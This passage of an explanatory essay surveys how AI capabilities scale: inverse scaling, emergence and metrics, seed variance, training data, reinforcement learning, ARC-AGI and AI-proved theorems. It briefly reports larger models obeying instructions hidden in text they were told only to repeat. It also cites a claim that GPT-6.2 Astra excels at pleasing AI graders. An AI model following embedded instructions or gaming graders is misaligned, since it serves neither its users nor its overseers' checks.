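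One of the winning tasks, Memo Trap, asks a model to write a quotation that ends in an unexpected word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models are more likely to choose "fonder" because they have learned the proverb better. Most of the model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer every time, so the task isn't ambiguous. This decline with size, called inverse scaling, comes directly from learning common phrases, which also lowers a model's loss on ordinary text.

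In U-shaped scaling, performance falls as models grow and then recovers. Another prize task tests a rule of logic called modus tollens. For example, the model has to say whether "John doesn't have a pet" follows from "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog". In most families the small models scored close to 100% and the large ones close to 0%, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted failure for any larger model. But GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. The correct answer to every question in this set is "Yes", so the small models may have tended to answer "Yes" whatever the question. Their high scores are therefore poor evidence that they could reason, though the large models' failure and GPT-4's recovery are harder to dismiss.

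McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some of these reversals happen because a task contains an easier one. If the question is what a beagle is *not*, a small model guesses. A larger model can link beagles with dogs but misses the "not", so it confidently chooses the wrong answer. A still larger model might handle both. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven prize tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. Performance can also improve and then worsen. Models that had to repeat text without obeying instructions hidden inside it improved up to about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse, because larger models were better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

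### How many tasks scale predictably

A contest that asks for strange tasks can't show how common strange behaviour is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at ordinary benchmarks instead. They took the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, plotted performance on each task against loss on held-out text, and sorted the tasks by the shape of the plot.

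| Category | What happens as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Performance improves, closely following a simple curve |
| Inverse | Performance gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Performance changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | Performance improves, but the points are widely scattered |
| Trendless | Performance shows no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | Performance stays flat and then rises steeply, in an S-shape |

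To count as predictable, a task had to fit this curve closely:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x measures error on the held-out text, and a, b and c are constants to fit. Plotting y against e^(cx) gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, passed. The other 28 fell into the remaining five categories and included well-known benchmarks.

Gadre and colleagues predicted an average error rate almost perfectly from largely the same experiments, but the 39% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know about a particular skill. That figure depends on the choice of curve, since performance on a breakthrough task also follows a regular shape, and other researchers fit S-curves to such tasks. An S-curve is hard to extend from its flat part, though, because the data there contain almost no information about when the rise will start. The models were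 also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the trendless tasks may just have been too hard for all of them.

Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend can depend on which held-out text a researcher uses to measure loss. Models trained on different text have to be compared by their loss on the same held-out text. The paper compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models did. Measuring loss on a set of 100 programming languages reversed that order for the same models and answers. RedPajama contains a lot of code, which presumably lowered its models' loss on the programming languages without making them any better at conversation. On HellaSwag,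 the two groups lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4 and on clearly different curves when it was measured on code.

The experimental set-up matters as well. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of a second project, which had trained models on several of the same collections and shared ten of the tasks. Three of the ten behaved differently:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects had used different numbers of answer options.
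- On MMLU, scores improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend and the other's did.

The BoolQ result is the least worrying, because the models without a trend covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. The CommonsenseQA result is more serious, because a forecaster who had seen a clean curve in one project would have had good reason to trust it, and it would have failed in the other. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually fix some of these problems, and they advise researchers to check that a scaling law holds in their own set-up before relying on it.

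### The objection that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation for emergence. They argued that models often improve smoothly, and that researchers create the jumps by using all-or-nothing scores. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that a model has the same chance, p, of getting each token right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself ten times:

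whole-answer accuracy = p^10

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model in the first row gets most tokens right, but it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher who saw only the final column might conclude that the ability was missing from the first model and appeared suddenly in the second. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent in practice, but they found that the formula still gave roughly the right shapes.

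"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains can result from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers counted, the ability to do the longer sums seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. The paper then scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, and on this measure the models improved steadily with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models got more answers completely right than chance would allow, which the earlier tests had been too short to detect.

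The researchers also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claims of emergence. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models. The error of these models fell smoothly with size, but an ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff.

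The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores. The arithmetic experiment is much stronger evidence, because the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they added that this did not explain the jumps or let them predict where one would occur.

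Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have real ones. Later researchers therefore looked for jumps in ability that remain under a different scoring method.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pretraining loss because they suspected that model size was the wrong measure. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute, because its developers trained it on more and better text. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks.

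Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model performed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

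To answer the objection about scoring, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and it too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which at first looks like support for the objection. But consider a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25:

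Brier score = (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

Until the loss reached the threshold, the models did no better than random guessing. Their Brier scores improved because they became less confident in wrong answers, not because they found more right ones, so steady improvement on a continuous measure does not necessarily show growing ability. The same thing may have happened in one of Schaeffer and colleagues' own tests, in which the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

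The new scores cover only the two sets of exam questions, so the jump in mathematics could still be partly an effect of scoring. Small models may also be failing on MMLU because they can't handle multiple-choice questions at all. Bhagia and colleagues' experiments suggest this, since accuracy jumped when they asked for a letter but not when they scored each possible answer separately. But Du and colleagues found that their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. They think MMLU differs because its content is harder.

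A loss threshold of 2.2 is of little use to anyone else, because losses from different developers aren't comparable. Du and colleagues found it only after testing the models. They had no way to predict which tasks have a threshold or where the next one lies, and they warn that larger models may not bring new ones. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that every jump comes from the choice of score.

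*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several statistics of a single small model during training, including its vocabulary and the length of the words it produced. They changed abruptly within the same short period, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. These changes are very different from a new ability in a large model, but all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused them, because the statistics are continuous.

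### Chance differences between training runs

A number called the random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so they can't show how much the results depend on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, varying only the seed at each size. They found that performance improved smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

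In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, most models either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will see a jump whenever one model falls in the failing group and the next in the successful group. That model's improvement is real, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

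Zhao and colleagues checked whether the two groups were an effect of scoring. They replaced exact matches with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the groups remained. They got a similar result in grammar, with models that learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a shortcut based on word order. Most of the larger models applied the correct rule every time, but some applied the shortcut every time, although all of them had the same data and settings.

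Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost far too much, so the researchers approximated it with a 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made 80 copies, replaced the final layers of each with random weights, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group close to zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all 80 copies scored around or above 25%. The two groups were still distinct when the researchers measured the loss on the answers, but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster and did not show the split.

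This is weaker evidence about large models than it first appears. A score near zero on a multiple-choice test means that the model isn't producing valid answers, so the experiment is mainly about learning a format. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also did consistently well on the mixture where some runs of the smaller model had succeeded and others had failed, so chance may matter only near the threshold. But that is where forecasters need help. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a forecast should give both the probability that a training run acquires an ability and how well the successful runs will perform. A company that trains its largest model only once can't measure that probability directly, because it sees a single outcome.

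### From token probabilities to multiple-choice accuracy

The 2023 paper implied that smoother scores would make abilities easier to predict. Two years later, its first author helped show that smoother scores are often not enough. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

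1. The model gives a probability to the correct option, out of everything that it could write next. This determines its loss on that option.
2. The researcher ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The model scores 1 if the correct option now has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

The second step does most of the damage, because it brings in the wrong options. Take an invented question with four options and two models:

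| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has a lower loss on the correct option, as a scaling law would predict, but it gets the question wrong. Its Brier score also gets worse because that score, though continuous, also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

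Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely each quantity followed compute. On ARC-Challenge, the set of science questions that Bhagia and colleagues had found hardest to predict, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the correct option's probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling that probability to the listed options reduced the share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

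There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, and this differs from question to question. The probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute grows, so the researchers think it might be possible to fit a separate curve to each wrong option. However, for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

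An all-or-nothing score can make predictable progress look sudden, and changing the score can fix that. A separate problem is that a score can depend on something nobody has forecast, such as the appeal of a wrong answer, and making the score smoother doesn't supply the missing information. Two surveys from 2026 come to similar conclusions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that careful metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it.

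### What users notice, and what nobody has tested

When the objection about scoring does apply, it helps forecasters. A developer that can predict the loss per token on a ten-token answer can work out when models will start to get the whole answer right. Whole-answer accuracy passes 50% when accuracy per token reaches about 93%, and a smooth curve fitted to smaller models' results may show roughly when that will happen. OpenAI used a similar idea to forecast GPT-4's programming scores.

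Whether a researcher with the right measurements could have predicted a jump in scores matters less to the people who use the model. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and a program with one wrong token may not run, so the rise from 0.6% to 90% in the ten-token example is a real change in what users can do with the model. All-or-nothing scores often match what people want, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the best metric may depend on human preferences.

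This kind of forecast also requires someone to choose the task, write the questions and collect the correct answers before the ability appears. So do the two-step methods that convert loss into scores. Without a test, even a perfect forecast of loss cannot predict performance on the task. Similarly, Pachocki expects new abilities as OpenAI's loss falls but cannot name them.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that this is normal, because people can ask a language model for almost anything and its developer can try only a small fraction of the possibilities. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also had language models predict whether real defendants would commit another crime. They strongly opposed using models for this, and chose the task to show how a model could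 develop a harmful ability without anyone having looked for it. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, which Wei and colleagues named as the prime candidates for future emergence. But that list contains only tasks that somebody had already thought of, and Wei and colleagues doubted that anyone knew the full range of what the existing models could do.

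## The view that models improve mainly where their training data reaches

A model can also gain an ability because its developer bought or generated training data for that ability. People who hold this view accept that larger models have lower loss, but they think such data explains most of the recent progress that users notice. They expect a model to stay weak at whatever its training data leaves out. If they are right, curves fitted to past models will not predict the gains that come from new data.

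### Data made for each skill

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that developers have greatly widened and improved their training data without clearly making models better at learning from it. His concern is sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to become competent in a field.

Some of Dwarkesh's evidence comes from job advertisements by Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data to AI developers. The jobs include turning old documents into polished Word files, drafting securities filings and writing market research. He estimates that at least hundreds of experts work on each skill, writing example solutions and scoring guides and explaining their reasoning. The industry that employs them earns billions of dollars a year. Developers clearly value such data, but their spending is weak evidence of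 how the models would have done without it, since a company might pay a lot for a small improvement.

He also describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data. The model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, and the successful ones serve as new training text, much like web pages in pretraining. This works only if some attempts succeed. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.08% chance of producing a success in eight attempts, and about a 10% chance in a thousand. Expert examples raise the model's initial success rate, so on this account reinforcement learning increases the demand for human data.

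Imitators also catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Rivals can use distillation, which means training on answers collected through a model's public interface. Those answers don't reveal the model's architecture or the training tricks behind it. From this, Dwarkesh infers that data drives most progress. This is the weakest part of his case, because researchers also take tricks with them when they change companies.

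If he is right, recruiters' advertisements may be a better guide to next year's skills than a loss curve, and anyone can read them.

### How much data people and models need

Dwarkesh estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions:

10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000  
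100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

He calls the gap close to a millionfold. That corresponds to about 200 trillion tokens, so it fits only the upper part of his range. He makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even counting the 16 years of life before that, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data.

One common reply is that evolution did humanity's pretraining. But the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the leading models take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained model in so little space, though it may have found very good learning rules. Another reply is that people also take in sights and sounds, which would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Dwarkesh points out that blind and deaf people have the same general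 intelligence as everyone else, despite taking in much less of this information.

A third possibility is that models are simply too small, since larger models learn more from each token. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, limits how much this can help. When a developer has divided compute optimally between parameters and data, shifting a little from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The penalty for limited size is then β/α times the penalty for limited data. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. The amount of data could therefore shrink by this factor:

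(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Original constants: (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) = 8.5  
Besiroglu and colleagues' constants: (1 + 0.3658/0.3478)^(1/0.3658) = 7.1

Dwarkesh's answer is about 10. The exact figure hardly matters because the gap to explain is 50,000 or more. The calculation is the best part of his argument, but it covers only models that learn the way Hoffmann's did, so a different learning method could do much better. He concludes that people are on a different curve.

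One weakness of comparing a leading model's trillions of training tokens with a person's 200 million words is that the model learns dozens of languages, most of the sciences and a great deal of law, and no person learns all that from so few words. Dwarkesh replies that models also need a great deal of training to learn additional skills. He says a trained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. That example is now much less convincing, because GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in Sharma, Thorat and Chopra's esoteric languages once it could run code, although it relied heavily on Python.

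Some of the gap may also come from how developers teach models. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people mostly learn from their own attempts and can look for the information they lack, whereas a model in pretraining reads whatever text comes next.

Poor sample efficiency need not make models less useful. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so Dwarkesh expects common office tasks to enter the training distribution easily. He expects more trouble with jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The research group Forethought is more optimistic about replacing human data. Its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that reinforcement learning can already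 produce better data than people do, so weak sample efficiency would slow progress but not stop it.

### Tests outside a known training distribution

Early tests of generalisation altered familiar questions. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) varied school mathematics problems and found that changes that should not have mattered, such as adding an irrelevant phrase, significantly lowered the scores of the leading models of the time. Those models are long out of date. It was also unclear whether the scores fell because the original questions had been too familiar or because the altered ones were too hard, since nobody outside the companies that built the models knew what they had been trained on.

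Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem by training their own models from scratch on an artificial task. Each question is a short string of letters and a list of operations to apply to it. The first operation, ROT13, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to write out each step before the answer, and the researchers knew exactly which combinations had appeared in training.

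| What the test asked for | Steps and answer both correct |
|---|---|
| Combinations from the training data | 100% |
| A new combination of operations from the training data | 0.01% |
| A familiar operation combined with a new one | 0% |
| New operations only | 0% |

The models often wrote the right steps but gave the wrong answer, or the reverse. After training on every pair of operations except two shifts in a row, they wrote the right steps for two shifts every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. After training only on ROT13 and the shift in one order, they always gave the right answer for the other order, because the order doesn't affect the result, but they never wrote the right steps. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

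Zhao, Tan and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends when they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the task. Their study clearly shows that a model can look as if it reasons and still depend completely on its training examples. But the training was extremely narrow. Seeing three combinations of two operations gives a model little basis for learning that operations can be combined freely, whereas a model trained on trillions of tokens has seen ideas combined in a great many ways.

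The paper also offers a theorem, which proves less than it seems to. If each answer's error lies between 0 and B, then

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no questions in common. If every test question is new, Δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 2B, though the error can never exceed B anyway. A model that generalised perfectly would be consistent with the theorem.

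In the same experiments, the models quickly learned the unseen operations when these made up about 0.015% of the examples in a further round of training. This is evidence against the idea that each skill takes enormous amounts of data. A skill close to what a model already knows may therefore take little extra data to add, though someone still has to know that it is missing.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

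On the third view, reinforcement learning can make rare successes common, but the first success has to come from something else. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is its ordinary average score. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

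Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Take two invented problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

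With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 very hard problems from a set of school mathematics, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Luck is even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass every test. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation let models solve problems that had been out of reach. That fits Dwarkesh's account well, since a stronger model's solutions are new data.

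A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because it can lose the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answers, to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the loss in the range of problems the model could solve therefore came from continuing to train it after pass@1 had nearly stopped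 improving.

They then trained a model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight. There was no correct attempt to reward, so training could only make the wrong attempts less likely, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their finished method raised pass@256 by 10 points on AIME 2025, but that is only three of the competition's 30 problems, and the gain on three larger benchmarks was at most 0.4 points. Failing 256 times is also weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely, where training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a correct attempt. Its remedy protects solutions the model already had but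 does not find new ones.

The most detailed accounting so far comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, which is reaching an answer before the limit on output tokens
- reliability, which is being right more often once finished
- reach, which is solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

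Greater reach accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of improvement on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that the trained model alone had solved, and only five (3.5%) held up on resampling or reading. When token limits were tight, most of the improvement came from finishing more answers within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better with 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on those problems.

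Yang's data also contain a little evidence against the third view. These models had trained almost entirely on mathematics. Among those whose developers disclosed the mix, nearly all had at most about 1% physics in their reinforcement learning data. Reliability on physics still rose in all 16 cases where the starting model usually finished in time, by about 3 points on average. Training on mathematics helped a little with physics, presumably because both need careful algebra.

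Experiments with artificial tasks have found more benefit from reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled what models saw at each stage of training. It found real gains at 128 attempts per problem, but only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming benchmarks more thoroughly, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no gain. Other work reviewed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) found that models can learn to combine skills from pretraining in new ways, while a theoretical result suggests that the base model must often already give the desired answers a reasonable probability. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based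 LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

These findings are compatible with one another. Reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities a short way beyond what it knows, and standard methods leave much of that potential unused. Combining known skills could still take a model a long way if a developer repeated the process many times with increasingly hard problems. However, all of the evidence comes from small open models, while leading developers train much larger models on much longer tasks. Outsiders cannot test whether GPT-6 Astra's base model would solve a problem in a thousand attempts, because OpenAI has not released it.

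### ARC-AGI

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test how well a system handles puzzles it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, a system has to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%, and according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) it made heavy use of synthetic training puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score a year later was 91.25%, with four teams above 85%. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can have little general knowledge, so narrow training must be able to produce a good deal of skill at these puzzles.

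ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score for each level depends on efficiency:

level score = (actions the human needed / actions the AI needed)²

The human baseline is the second best of ten first-time players, and a level's score can't exceed 100%. A model that takes ten times as many actions as that player earns 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that people had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

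The early failures looked much like what the third view predicts. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which both models often mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted its moves on a theory about a ball and a paddle.

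Scores then rose within months:

| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, did badly at simple puzzle games. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model saves from one move to the next, while OpenAI's preserves the model's earlier reasoning. Retaining this reasoning and compressing long histories tripled the score, so some of what had looked like poor generalisation was due to lost memory.

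GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always need far more experience than people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. However, the model's weights do not change during play, so learning a game's rules this way is different from learning during training. Its skill at exploring new games could have come from training on a very large number of other games.

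Some evidence suggests that developers did this. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its results on ARC-AGI-3 with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar puzzles, though a test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and measuring how much each contributed would require Anthropic's training records.

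The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will contain tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### Solutions to open problems

An open problem in mathematics is a stricter test than a puzzle because developers have no solution to put in the training data. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25, so the work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n^2.25. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* notes that the matrix multiplication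 question had been open since 1969. It also covers independent proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that some easily described polynomials cannot be calculated efficiently.

These results show that models can do more than retrieve and lightly edit what they have read. Nobody had written down a proof that the exponent is 2.25, and a model that repeated the literature on unit distances would have agreed with Erdős. The matrix result and the Riemann proof are also both formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they are not just text that resembles mathematics.

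The claim that progress follows data coverage is harder to refute, because a new theorem may still have a proof made from familiar parts. The mathematical literature contains an enormous number of lemmas and techniques, and a model that keeps trying combinations of them could succeed where people gave up. Thezvi's *AI #196* records that Anthropic used Claude to cut the first Lean version of the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. According to Faisal, ARC Prize summed up the year by saying that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. However, Root.cz reports that many of the November results share one framework based on the geometry of tensors, and sees this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools. If mathematicians find no close ancestor of that framework in earlier work, it will be the best evidence yet of new methods.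 The Riemann proof is harder to interpret this way because Alpöge may have contributed some of the main ideas.

A model may also have practised a type of task without having seen the particular problem. The proof checker Lean can check any number of attempted proofs without human help, so a developer can give a model as much practice at proving theorems as its budget allows. If the model then proves a new theorem, it has extrapolated to a new input, but in the field where developers can generate training data most easily.

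This matters for fields in which no program can check the answer. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's judgement, supported by mostly negative user feedback, and nobody has measured it carefully. The pattern is what one would expect if reinforcement learning improves a model mainly on what the reward can capture. Yang's evidence of transfer from mathematics to physics doesn't show that skills transfer to fields without checkable answers, because physics problems have them too. It is still unknown whether skill at proofs carries over to management or legal strategy, and progress on such messy tasks has been uneven.

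### Telling whether a test is new to a model

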